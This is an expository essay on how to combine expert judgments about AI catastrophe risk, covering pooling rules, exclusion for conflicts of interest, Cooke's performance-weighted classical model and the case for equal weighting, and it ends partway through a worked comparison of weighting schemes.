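# Whose Judgments Count: Rules for Excluding or Down-Weighting Experts When Views on AI Risk Are Combined

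## Combining expert judgments: the basic ideas

Expert aggregation combines several specialists' judgments on one question into a single answer. Analysts have used it in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies, and governments now need it for artificial intelligence (AI). The United Nations and the European Union each have a scientific panel on AI, and a large group of researchers writes the International AI Safety Report for governments. Because AI experts disagree widely about how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe, each of these bodies needs some rule, written or unwritten, for whose views to include in its assessment and how much weight to give each.

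Suppose a government asks five experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, meaning that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The *aggregate* is the single estimate that combines these five. The *pooling rule* is the formula for combining them, such as a mean or a median. An expert's *weight* is the share of influence their estimate has on the aggregate. Equal weighting gives each expert a weight of one fifth, and excluding an expert means giving them a weight of zero.

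### Why the estimates rest on judgment

An insurer can check a flood-risk model against flood records. AI has no such records, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, after a workshop with 22 specialists. The catastrophes being modelled have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Modellers cannot validate a risk model without the outcomes it is meant to help people avoid. Realistic experiments cannot replace those outcomes, because close-to-real test environments are intractable, according to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They recommend asking experts under a formal procedure, as engineers do in other fields when data are sparse.

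Laboratory evidence fills only part of the gap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capabilities that could undermine human control improved in tests after January 2025, but it is still unclear whether they would scale into a loss of control outside the laboratory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the available evaluations, rates the plausibility of such scenarios as weak and attributes this to immature evaluation methods rather than low risk. The thin evidence therefore supports neither the expert who says 0.1% nor the one who says 50%.

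The pace of change makes this worse. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models describe one attack against one set of defences at one point in time, while attackers and defenders change their practices from month to month. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the International AI Safety Report calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which the technology advances quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly.

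Expert judgment does not make up for all this, because experts also struggle without earlier data to calibrate on. Jackson and colleagues regard the growing reliance on experts as partly a way to compensate for poor evaluations. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgment in safety engineering, distinguishes people whose views get extra weight because of their qualifications and authority from people who make especially accurate forecasts. When events are frequent, anyone can check whether the two groups overlap, but for rare disasters there are too few past cases to tell. Past events don't show which of the five experts are good, so an official, a chair or a survey team has to decide whom to listen to.

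### Inviting, keeping and combining

An organization can apply rules about whose judgments count when it invites experts, when it decides which of their answers to keep, and when it combines the remaining answers. Much of the argument about formulas concerns only the last stage, after a lot of the selection has already happened.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, made choices at all three points. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. They recruited experts through a database they had compiled, other participants' nominations, professional networks and a public form on which people could put themselves forward. Participants needed either two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The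 team could count refusals among people from the database and the nominations, where 163 of the 826 invited (20%) completed the survey. Most of the selection in these groups came from invitees deciding whether to take part, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry about AI more than their peers do.

The choice of whom to ask can greatly change a combined estimate. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares them with the audience of a talk at Harvard University, who gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began. Self-selection does not explain the whole difference, since the wording and answer format differed slightly and more than two years of AI progress separated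 the surveys. Still, if a government drew its panel from that audience, an expert who said 50% would be close to the panel's average. On a less extreme question, whether AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians from mid-2026 of 62% for AI experts, 35% for the general public, and 70% for superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records on short-range questions.

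Choices about which answers to keep are easier to miss. Saeri and colleagues had 272 participants but asked each to rate severity only for risks within their expertise, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. They admit that this may collect the views of those most alarmed about each subject. They also left ratings of risk to AI systems' own welfare out of their main figures because their scale of harms did not cover harm to an AI.

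Some organisers drop answers for being extreme. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the statistical literature, describes one version, the "trimmed opinion pool", which removes some forecasts before averaging the rest. Removing 0.1% and 50% from the five experts' answers lowers the mean from 15.2% to 8.7%.

Others drop answers because of a conflict of interest, a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias someone's judgment or appear to. If the 50% expert campaigns for a ban on advanced AI and the government excludes only that person, the mean is 6.5%. If instead the 0.1% expert works for an AI company and the government excludes only that person, the mean is 19%. Both exclusions follow the same principle, but the means differ almost threefold, so the result depends on whose stake the organisers notice. If the government noticed both stakes and excluded both experts,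 the mean would be 8.7%, the same as after trimming the extremes.

Saeri and colleagues excluded nobody for having a stake. They kept panellists with a stake out of the design and analysis, collected answers anonymously and published only aggregates, which they expected to limit the influence of individual interests. Anonymity can protect a panellist from an employer's pressure, but it doesn't change the weight of their answer in the mean. In a panel of five, an anonymous estimate of 50% still adds ten percentage points.

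### Three pooling rules

Combining estimates can be better than picking one expert because errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe were 10%. The mean of the five estimates would be off by 5.2 percentage points, while an expert picked at random would be off by 14.8 on average. Rae and Alexander call this bracketing, and they make clear that the benefit disappears when every estimate falls on the same side of the truth. If the true chance were 60%, above every estimate, the mean would do no better on average than a random pick.

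The commonest pooling rule is the weighted average, or linear opinion pool:

$$P = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives and $w_i$ is that expert's weight. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1, as in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012). With equal weights, the aggregate is the ordinary mean, which is 15.2% for the five experts. If the government gave a weight of 0.6 to the expert who gave 1% and 0.1 to each of the others, the aggregate would be 8.1%.

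The median is the middle estimate once the estimates stand in order, or the average of the two middle ones when their number is even:

$$P = p_{((n+1)/2)} \text{ for odd } n, \qquad P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{(n/2)} + p_{(n/2+1)}\right) \text{ for even } n$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest estimate. For the five experts it is 5%.

The geometric mean of odds works on odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. With equal weights the rule is:

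$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \frac{p_2}{1-p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

The five experts' odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. Their product is 1 to about 7.5 million, and the fifth root of that is 1 to 23.7, a probability of about 4.0%. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, this method is the same as taking the ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds, so it measures the gap between two experts by how many times larger one's odds are than the other's.

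With exclusions and pooling rules side by side, the same five answers give:

| Answers kept | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Without 0.1% and 50% | 8.7% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Without 50% | 6.5% | 3% | 1.9% |
| Without 0.1% | 19% | 12.5% | 9.7% |

The lowest and highest entries differ by a factor of ten. Trimming both ends nearly halves the mean and raises the geometric mean of odds, because each rule is sensitive to a different end of the range. The 50% expert contributes 10 of the mean's 15.2 percentage points. If the 0.1% expert said 0.01% instead, the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 4.0% to 2.6%. An expert who says 0% pulls it to zero, at least under the usual convention, which *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) sets out, and so has something close to a veto. None of these changes affects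 the median, which would also stay at 5% if the 50% expert went to 99%.

Real panels have the same kind of spread as the five invented experts. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and a politician could truthfully quote either figure as what the researchers think.

Which formula is right depends on why the experts differ. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work this out for pairs of estimates. Averaging is correct when the uncertainty is about which expert's picture of the situation applies. The geometric mean of odds is exact when, for example, both experts are repeating the same evidence. If each has independent evidence and they started from the same prior belief, the odds should be multiplied. These rules combine estimates of 30% and 80% into 55%, 57% and 63% respectively, the last assuming an even-odds prior.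 The results can differ far more with five low estimates, where multiplying the odds on that prior would put the chance of catastrophe at one in 7.5 million, below what any of the five experts believes. Almost nobody would defend multiplying the odds for AI, where experts read much the same papers. The other two rules each fit in part, because the experts share most of their evidence but also disagree about which picture of AI is true, so choosing between the mean and the geometric mean is a matter of judgment.

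### Accuracy, calibration and legitimacy

*Accuracy* is closeness to the truth. In Rae and Alexander's example of a jar of 250 marbles, a guess of 240 is more accurate than a guess of 230. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. When a well-calibrated expert gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them occurs. The mathematician Roger Cooke, whose method of scoring experts on test questions is the best known, also calls calibration "statistical accuracy". A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gives the long-run chance of rain every day will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow.

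Measuring calibration takes many outcomes, and an AI catastrophe offers at most a few. If the century passes without one, the expert who said 0.1% will look best of the five, but there would have been a four-in-five chance of that outcome even if the expert who said 20% was right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that even experts who know today's systems well have no track record of forecasting human-level AI, which makes them hard to calibrate. Saeri and colleagues accordingly describe their panel means as summaries of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

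*Legitimacy* is the standing a body or procedure has with the people it advises or binds, together with its moral claim to that standing. It is distinct from accuracy. Jackson and colleagues consider replacing human experts with language models. They expect that policymakers may distrust the models' estimates even where these are at least as accurate as human ones, because the models lack the experts' institutional authority. Conversely, a panel with excellent credentials and balanced membership can give a poor estimate that everyone accepts.

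### Five positions

Cooke and his followers would weight the five experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know. Defenders of equal weighting would screen experts for credentials or experience, then weight everyone who passes equally. People who worry most about conflicts of interest would exclude the campaigner and the company employee, or keep them from answering questions in which they have a stake. Advocates of structured group methods such as Delphi would show the five one another's reasons and let them revise their estimates before combining them. Those who distrust a single combined number would give the government the whole range, from 0.1% to 50%, with the reasons behind each estimate.

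## Weighting experts by their scores on test questions

Cooke developed the method of weighting experts by test scores at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s, and analysts have since used it to study nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets. Experts answer a set of *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers can check, along with the uncheckable questions the government cares about.

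Cooke calls the method the *classical model*, after classical statistics, in which a researcher tests how well data fit a hypothesis. The method treats each expert as a hypothesis and the true answers to the seed questions as the data.

### From three numbers to a weight

Suppose a government wants to know what percentage of large companies will suffer a serious AI-enabled break-in in 2030. An analyst asks each expert for three numbers: a 5% quantile, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below; a median, which the expert thinks it is equally likely to fall above or below; and a 95% quantile, which the expert thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Expert A answers 5, 15 and 25. Expert B answers 40, 50 and 60. Each claims a 90% chance that the truth lies inside their range, but the ranges don't overlap.

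The analyst also asks both experts for the same three numbers on, say, ten seed questions from the same field. One question might be what percentage of companies reported such a break-in last year, if a regulator has the figure but has not published it.

An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers to each question into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth should land below the 5% quantile 5% of the time, in each of the two middle bins 45% of the time, and above the 95% quantile 5% of the time. The analyst counts where the true answers actually landed and measures the gap with the relative entropy:

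$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$ is the expected share in each bin and $s_i$ is the observed share in bin $i$. $D$ is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. With $N$ seed questions, the calibration score is

$$C = \Pr\left(\chi^2_3 \geq 2ND\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a random quantity with a chi-square distribution and three degrees of freedom. When an expert's probabilities are right and there are many questions, $2ND$ follows that distribution. So $C$ is a p-value: the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near zero means that luck is a poor excuse.

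An expert could get a high calibration score with very wide ranges, which help nobody, so there is also an information score. For one question it is

$$K = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the share of the whole plausible range that bin $i$ takes up. The plausible range normally runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave (or the true answer, if it lies further out), plus a tenth at each end. For a percentage the analyst can use 0 to 100. On that scale, as Hanea and Nane (2021) calculate in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, answers of 5, 15 and 25 score 1.21, while the vaguer 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. The expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions.

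The weight is the product of the two scores, provided that calibration reaches a cutoff $\alpha$:

$$w \propto C \times K \ \text{ if } C \geq \alpha, \qquad w = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The cutoff is meant to encourage honesty, and Cooke proved that with it, an expert who answers many questions can expect the most weight by stating what they really believe, and only by doing that. The proof doesn't determine how high the cutoff should be. In the usual version, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cutoff, from the lowest, which keeps everyone, to the highest, which keeps only the best-calibrated. For each cutoff, the analyst combines the remaining experts' judgments and scores the result on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cutoff that gives the highest score.

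An analyst could instead search directly for the weights that make the aggregate perform best on the seed questions. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, rejected this approach because, on real data, it could give a well-calibrated expert less weight than a badly calibrated one.

The last step applies the linear opinion pool to whole distributions instead of single numbers. The analyst turns each expert's three numbers into a distribution by spreading 5% of the probability evenly below the 5% quantile, 45% between that quantile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95% quantile, and 5% above the 95% quantile. The aggregate is the weighted average of these distributions.

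### Two experts, ten seed questions

Suppose the true answers to ten test questions fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across expert A's four bins, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 across expert B's. Suppose also that B generally gives narrower ranges and so has an information score of 2, compared with A's 1.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| $2ND$ | 0.89 | 15.0 |
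| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score (assumed) | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

B expected one answer in ten to fall outside the stated ranges, but six did. A's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer in each outer bin.

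B's narrower ranges hardly help. B would need an information score of about 460 to match A's weight, but Hanea and Nane found no score above 3.81 among the experts in the studies before 2006. The information score therefore matters only between experts who are about equally well calibrated, as Cooke intended.

For the break-in question, the aggregate depends heavily on the weights. Equal weighting gives quantiles of about 6, 35 and 59, with the median in the gap between the two experts' ranges, where neither expects the answer to be. Performance weighting without a cutoff gives about 5, 15 and 31. With the cutoff, the aggregate is the same as expert A's estimate.

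Most real experts score badly, as B does. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, found that only 133 of the 516 experts who took part in 49 studies after 2006 had a calibration score above 0.05.

A more accurate expert can get a lower calibration score. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give identical ranges on ten questions and differ only in that one expert's median is exactly right four times. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the model counts a true answer that equals the median as falling below it, so too many answers land in one bin. Hanea and Nane advise ignoring differences of this size and taking a score seriously when it drops below about 0.05.

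### Cooke's case for testing

Cooke and Goossens think that people who combine expert opinions often have different goals. Some want a census of what a field believes. For that purpose, US guidance on earthquake hazards allowed an outlier on a panel of five to have a weight of a hundredth instead of a fifth. Others want a political consensus, with equal weights and a balanced number of seats for each group of stakeholders. Cooke wants what he calls rational consensus, in which the parties agree on a scientific method before anyone knows the result, then accept that result as the group's view, even if some members privately disagree. A party that later wants to reject the result has to show that the method broke some requirement of science.

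Cooke set out the requirements in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Cooke and Goossens list them under four headings, the first of which combines two ideas, so it is easier to count five:

- Reproducibility: competent reviewers must be able to get the same results.
- Accountability: the experts' names and assessments, and all the processing tools, are open to review.
- Empirical control: organisers check experts' numbers against facts.
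- Neutrality: the method encourages experts to say what they really think and doesn't bias the result.
- Fairness: nobody prejudges an expert before seeing how they did.

In practice, analysts publish the experts' names and the assessments but don't say in the open literature who gave which.

Equal weighting can satisfy most of this list, but it doesn't provide empirical control. An organiser who gives A and B half the weight each has not checked whether either can put a sensible range around an unknown number. This objection seems to me the strongest part of Cooke's case, and it doesn't depend on any statistics.

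Under his fairness principle, Cooke would admit both an anti-AI campaigner and an AI company's employee to a panel, which conflict-of-interest rules would not allow. He would test both and weight them by their scores. But the test covers only questions with checkable answers, so an expert with a stake could answer the seed questions honestly, earn a high weight, and then slant the answer to the question that matters. Mixing seed questions in among the others makes this harder, though Hanea and Nane expect experts to recognise some of them.

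Cooke asked critics to name a further condition for rational consensus and show that the model breaks it. Hanea and Nane know of nobody who has done so, though they acknowledge that part of the field considers the model inappropriate. But critics hardly need a new condition, because they can object under an existing one, empirical control, that checking experts on the seed questions does not check them on the questions of interest, where their skill may not carry over. Cooke and Goossens accept that if differences between experts did not persist beyond the seed questions, this would "cast a long shadow" over performance weighting.

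### The Delft database

Cooke and Goossens collected 45 real-world expert panels, with 521 experts and more than 67,000 individual judgments, on subjects from leaking flanges to the Montserrat volcano. Clients had commissioned the studies and accepted the results. Measured by the product of calibration and information, performance weighting beat both equal weighting and the panel's best single expert in 27 of the 45 panels. Equal weighting did best in one. The equally weighted aggregate was usually slightly less well calibrated than the performance-weighted one and much vaguer.

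Results from more recent panels look similar. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, reports that performance weighting had a higher combined score in 53 of 58 studies since 2006.

All of these figures are in-sample, meaning that the analysts judged the weights on the same ten questions they had used to set them. Performance weighting is likely to do well on such a test because it gives more weight to experts who did well on those questions and uses the cutoff that made the aggregate look best on them.

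### Clemen's objection

In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen argued that weights should be judged on questions that played no part in setting them. The questions of interest would be the ideal test, but analysts rarely learn the answers to those, so Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and checked how well the new aggregate predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting won in nine of the 14 Delft studies he tested, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng published two larger follow-ups. The first, with 28 studies, found a significant advantage for performance weighting, but the second, with 40, did not.

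Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the aggregate probability of heads is 0.5. Removing one tail leaves more heads than tails, so the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight and the aggregate probability of heads rises to 0.68. The removed tail therefore gets a probability of only 0.32. Removing a head has the reverse effect. Over all ten tosses, this makes the likelihood of the results about a hundred times lower than under the original weights, even though nothing is wrong with those weights.

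Taking out a question always tilts the weights towards the experts who got it wrong, so the bias is real. But the coin example is an extreme case, and it doesn't show how much of Clemen's weak result came from the bias and how much from weights that don't generalise.

Colson and Cooke therefore ran a different test on 33 studies from after 2006. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the aggregate on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten seed questions). Averaged over the splits, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen about once in a thousand tries. The count was also 26 when 70% of the questions were used to set the weights, and 25 when 90% were. But with only 20% to 40%, it dropped to 19 or 20, which is consistent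 with chance.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting won in 42.

This answers Clemen's basic worry, but performance weighting's advantage is a bit narrower than it looks from the counts. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, it was less well calibrated than equal weighting, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54. It won because it was more informative, by a factor of about two in Colson and Cooke's data, and according to Cooke, doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the range. That is a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable number, but a government that worries mostly about rare disasters might prefer the wider range, which is more likely to include the disaster.

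The ratio of the two methods' scores varied widely around the average, from 0.44 in a panel on surgical procedures to about 7.5 in one on errors by flight crews. Of the study features Colson and Cooke examined, the best predictor of this ratio was how well calibrated the best expert was. The number of experts and the number of seed questions had almost no predictive value. When no expert on a panel reached a calibration score of 0.05, the typical advantage of performance weighting was only 14%, compared with 54% when at least one expert did.

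Cooke co-authored both evaluations, and Colson and Cooke disagree with some of the earlier researchers about whether their code was right. But the data and software are available to anyone who wants to rerun the comparison.

### Are the medians closer to the truth?

The tests so far measure performance by Cooke's own scores. Clemen suggested a simpler measure, the distance between the aggregate's median and the true answer. The classical model does not reward a median for being close to the truth, so this is a reasonably independent check.

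Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi compared ways of combining expert judgments across the 49 studies. Their baseline was the plain average of the experts' medians, which is what a committee would probably calculate. They report that the median of the performance-weighted distributions was 58% closer to the truth than the baseline, the performance-weighted average of medians was 43% closer, and the median of equally weighted distributions was 29% closer.

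These percentages come from dividing the baseline's error by the other method's error. "58% closer" means that the baseline's error was 1.58 times as large, so performance weighting cut the error by about 37%. Equal weighting of whole distributions cut it by about 22% without any test questions. Compared with equal weighting, performance weighting reduced the error by roughly 18%. That improvement is still worth having, but a good part of the gain over the baseline comes from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly.

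The 2019 comparison also seems to be in-sample, since it tests the optimised weights on the seed questions that produced them. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani made an out-of-sample comparison by trying every way of splitting the seed questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke report that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of the 75 million predictions. Those predictions overlap heavily, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be, but the result points in the same direction as the 2019 comparison.

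Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi also tested whether experts differ in skill. If good scores were just luck, shuffling the answers among a panel's members should produce similar scores. They shuffled each panel 1,000 times, and in 20 of the 49 studies the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. By luck alone, we would expect two or three such studies. Experts do seem to differ in skill, at least on seed questions, though Cooke and his colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of the studies the experts may have been interchangeable.

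They conclude from this that equal weighting is refuted, because it assumes that experts don't differ. But someone can believe that experts differ and still prefer equal weights because they think ten questions are too few to show who is better. Bolger and Rowe have made a fuller, related case for equal weights.

### One or two experts with all the weight

In 15 of the 45 Delft panels, a single expert received all the weight. This is a normal result of the optimised cutoff, which, according to Cooke, typically leaves only one or two experts with any influence on the aggregate. An official who has invited twenty specialists may find it hard to explain to most of them why their judgments had no effect.

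When clients ask about zero weights, Cooke and Goossens answer that an expert with zero weight still has value, because the other experts have already contributed what that expert knows. Hanea and Nane add that every expert helps to set the plausible range. In their example, a panel on ice sheets, only Experts 1 and 7 had any weight, but removing Expert 3, who had none, lowered the aggregate's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

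The argument about knowledge works when the excluded experts roughly agree with the included ones, but it fails for A and B. A's range of 5 to 25 doesn't include B's view that the answer is probably about 50. B's answers to the seed questions might justify excluding B, but the client ought to know that the aggregate no longer includes B's opinion.

The expert with the most weight can also change when a few seed questions are left out. In a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of the weight, depending on which questions were left out. They accept that this kind of test supports the method in general and not any particular set of weights.

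In milder versions, an analyst can fix the cutoff at 0.05 or 0.01 and keep everyone above it, or drop the cutoff and weight everyone by their scores. Cooke warns, though, that making this choice after seeing the results gives up the guarantee that the scoring rewards honest answers. Cooke and Goossens tell clients who prefer equal weights that there is no scientific objection, as long as the equally weighted aggregate is acceptably calibrated. Test questions can therefore be used to check equal weights as well as to replace them.

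### How much depends on the questions

Small changes in the seed results can greatly change an expert's weight. If two of B's six misses had fallen inside the ranges, the bin counts would have been 2, 3, 3 and 2, and B's calibration score would have risen from 0.002 to about 0.10. That is above the 0.05 cutoff, so B would have had about 20% of the weight instead of none.

Real panels show the same sensitivity. In a Dutch study of property investment with 16 seed questions, Cooke and Goossens removed the questions one at a time. Removing any one of eight questions moved the aggregate about as much as the experts differed from each other, because two portfolio managers swapped places in the calibration ranking, which changed who made the cutoff.

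In Cooke's judgment, ten test questions reveal only large differences in skill between experts. With so few questions, $2ND$ also doesn't follow the chi-square distribution closely. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions when there are no more than 35 questions of interest and the experts can spare a day.

General-knowledge questions are unsuitable for scoring experts, because earlier work by Cooke and colleagues found that performance on them does not predict performance in the expert's own field. Even questions from the right field can be poorly chosen. For a study of space debris, the analysts asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens call that choice of questions unsuccessful.

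They also say that nobody can adjust the performance measures for political convenience. That is true of the formulas, but whoever writes the seed questions in the classical model has much of the power that a committee chair would have elsewhere. A government body would need to agree on those questions before it knew who would do well on them.

### Could it work for AI risk?

No published study seems to apply the full classical model to AI risk, though researchers in the area know about it. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes replacing human panels with language models, includes Cooke's performance weighting among the established methods it surveys, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites Cooke's work. But Saeri and colleagues let their panellists judge their own expertise.

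*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes two responses that a test might catch. Experts estimated how much AI would help criminals who attack smaller companies with ransomware. One expert apparently ignored the baseline figure and gave a number three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task linked to a risk factor, although an AI that can do harder tasks should help attackers more. The researchers had no true answers to compare against, so they measured whether experts who strayed from the panel's consensus also reported more uncertainty. This is a sensible check for carelessness, but a confident dissenter who was right would score badly on it.

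Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by whether they concern the subject itself or a neighbouring one, and by whether the answer lies in the future or in unpublished records. Invented AI examples might look like this:

| | Answer comes out after the study | Answer exists but is unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk itself | The success rate on hacking tasks that a new model's safety report will give next month | The number of AI-written scam messages that a bank caught last year |
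| Neighbouring subject | The total that police will record in ransom payments next quarter | The average time that an insurer's clients took to repair ordinary software flaws |

Questions in the top left are the best and those in the bottom right are a last resort. Good questions are especially hard to find for AI because the most relevant unpublished numbers belong to AI companies, whose employees may already know them. If they do, a seed question about a lab's internal tests would measure who works there. Predictions about the next few months are safer, though a company's staff will have an advantage with those too.

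A panel on AI risk would also mix specialists in hacking, biology, economics and machine learning, and a good score in one field is weak evidence of good judgment in the others. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels with their own seed questions where resources allow. Cooke and Goossens estimate that an ordinary study takes one to three person-months, so running several panels would take substantial work.

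A deeper problem is that analysts use the classical model for quantities, but the five experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at anything from 0.1% to 50% were each giving a probability for a single event. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but it needs many more seed questions, hardly anyone has used it, and the standard software doesn't include it.

A body could ask experts for a quantity, such as how many people AI will kill this century, but their answers might not show how likely they think a catastrophe is. An expert who gives catastrophe a 1% chance and one who gives it 0.1% would both place it above their 95% quantile, and they might write down the same three quantiles. The probability of catastrophe in each expert's distribution would then depend on the analyst's rule for filling in the ends. Asking for a 99% quantile as well wouldn't help much, because it would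 take about 100 seed questions to expect even one true answer above a well-calibrated expert's 99% quantile.

According to Cooke and Goossens, an analyst who can't find relevant seed questions can't reach rational consensus and should aim for a census or a political consensus instead. This probably applies to estimates of human extinction, even setting aside whether skill on questions that resolve in months carries over to questions about the end of the century.

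The individual inputs to a risk model are better candidates for this kind of weighting, such as how many criminal groups will use AI, how often their attacks will succeed, and how much each attack will cost. Past values exist for most of these, and new ones come out every quarter. In the ransomware study, the experts disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage done than about probabilities, so the estimates that most need weighting are also the easiest to write test questions for.

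## Equal weight for everyone who passes an expertise screen

A body that cannot find relevant test questions usually decides who counts as an expert, then gives each expert equal weight when combining their answers.

Defenders of this rule mostly accept that experts differ in skill, but think nobody can measure the differences well enough to use them. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who study judgment and forecasting, made the best-known version of this argument in their 2015 *Risk Analysis* article *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*.

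### Bolger and Rowe against Cooke

Bolger and Rowe mainly criticised Cooke's classical model, but they meant their argument to apply to any scheme in which organisers impose unequal weights. In Rae and Alexander's summary, an expert's score on seed questions depends largely on skill at putting uncertainty into numbers, which is different from knowing the subject. Someone who knows little about AI but gives suitably wide ranges could outscore an AI engineer whose best guesses are closer to the truth but whose ranges are too narrow. Bolger and Rowe saw no reason to expect the higher scorer to do better on the questions a government needs answered.

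Cooke answered that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think good calibration on seed questions would fail to carry over to other questions. So each side thinks the other has the burden of proof. In a reply with the same title as the original article, Cooke (2015) also complained that the critics had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. The journal also published Winkler's commentary, *Equal Versus Differential Weighting in Combining Forecasts* (2015). Bolger and Rowe (2015) ended the exchange with *There is Data, and then there is Data*, insisting in the subtitle that only experimental evidence would settle the matter.

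Cooke's later data support him, but only on seed questions. Performance weighting usually did better than equal weighting on held-out seed questions, and it also did better when Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the data to 530 experts in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. Bolger and Rowe's objection concerns the step from seed questions to the real ones, and nobody can run an experiment to test that step for an AI catastrophe.

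With equal weighting, a body also doesn't have to rank its own members, write a test, or defend the zero weights that Cooke's method often gives. A body whose members represent different countries or disciplines may care more about this than about a modest gain in accuracy.

### A plain average against estimated weights

Suppose experts A and B each estimate how many companies will suffer an AI-enabled break-in. Their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. A's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is $\sigma_A = 10$ and B's is $\sigma_B = 12$. If A gets weight $w$ and B gets the rest, the aggregate's typical error is

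$$\sqrt{w^2\sigma_A^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_B^2}$$

The best weight for A is $\sigma_B^2/(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)$, or 0.59. An organiser doesn't know the true errors, so suppose the organiser scores both experts on ten test questions and puts the results into the formula instead. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the typical errors come out like this:

| How the organiser sets the weights | B's typical error is 12 | B's typical error is 20 |
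|---|---|---|
| Best possible weights | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Equal weights | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Weights estimated from ten questions | 8.0 | 9.3 |

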